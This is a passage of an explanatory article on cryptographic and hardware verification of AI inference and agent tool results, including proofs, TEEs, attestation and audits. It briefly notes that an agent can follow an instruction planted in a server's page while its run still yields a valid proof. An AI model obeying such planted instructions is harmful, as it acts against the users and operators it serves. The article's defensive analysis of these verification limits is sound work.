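The preferred remedy is to generate the proof next to the database and have the database sign the commitment, so the agent asking for the proof never handles the fare. If the database cannot produce proofs, it can send the agent a signed fare. A third option ties the proof to a hardware attestation, which shows that a particular program read the fare. Gopalakrishna tested that option only with a simulated attestation authority.

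The system excludes proofs of a language model's inference, but zkAgent has a related limit. Its proofs for tool results can show that the airline's server sent a fare of 380 euros, so the provider cannot invent one, but they cannot show that the airline entered the right fare. If the server sends a page with a planted instruction and the model follows it, the proof of the whole run will still be valid. Gopalakrishna considers source integrity, rather than the computation needed for proving, the main limitation of using cryptography to enforce rules on agents.

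### Who would pay for a proof

Anthropic wants proofs of inference for several purposes. The proofs could show customers that a reseller had not swapped the model or that an attacker had not altered its output. They could also support internal security and help verify that companies comply with requirements to pace AI development. A mathematical proof is more attractive for this last purpose because the parties may be rivals or governments that do not trust one another's hardware.

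Wang considers NanoZK suitable for audits and for medical, legal or regulatory decisions that can wait a few minutes, but not for live chat. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* proposes that when an agent pays for an AI service, a program on a blockchain should hold the money and release it only after checking a proof that the agreed computation ran. The two sides would not have to trust each other or wait for someone to settle a dispute.

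Others think complete proofs require too much computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) call the overhead of existing systems prohibitive and propose lighter checks based on sampling. Grigor and colleagues designed VET to accept several kinds of evidence, so a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof for a small local tool and a Web Proof for the large model. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (December 2025) described zero-knowledge proofs as infeasible for models with billions of parameters, a judgment that FlashProve has since made outdated. The proposed rollup system relies mainly on TEEs, which require less computation, and uses occasional zero-knowledge proofs as spot checks in case someone has compromised the hardware.

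noze recommends hardware attestation to companies that need evidence for an auditor today, and large providers are moving in that direction. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference based on TEEs, according to Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. Cost is only part of the reason. A TEE can keep a prompt secret from the provider, while a provider that generates a zero-knowledge proof normally reads the prompt in full.

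TEE-based services have also had problems. Miller describes a campaign in which security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. A proof of inference would not have prevented such a leak, because a provider can compute every answer correctly and still copy the prompt.
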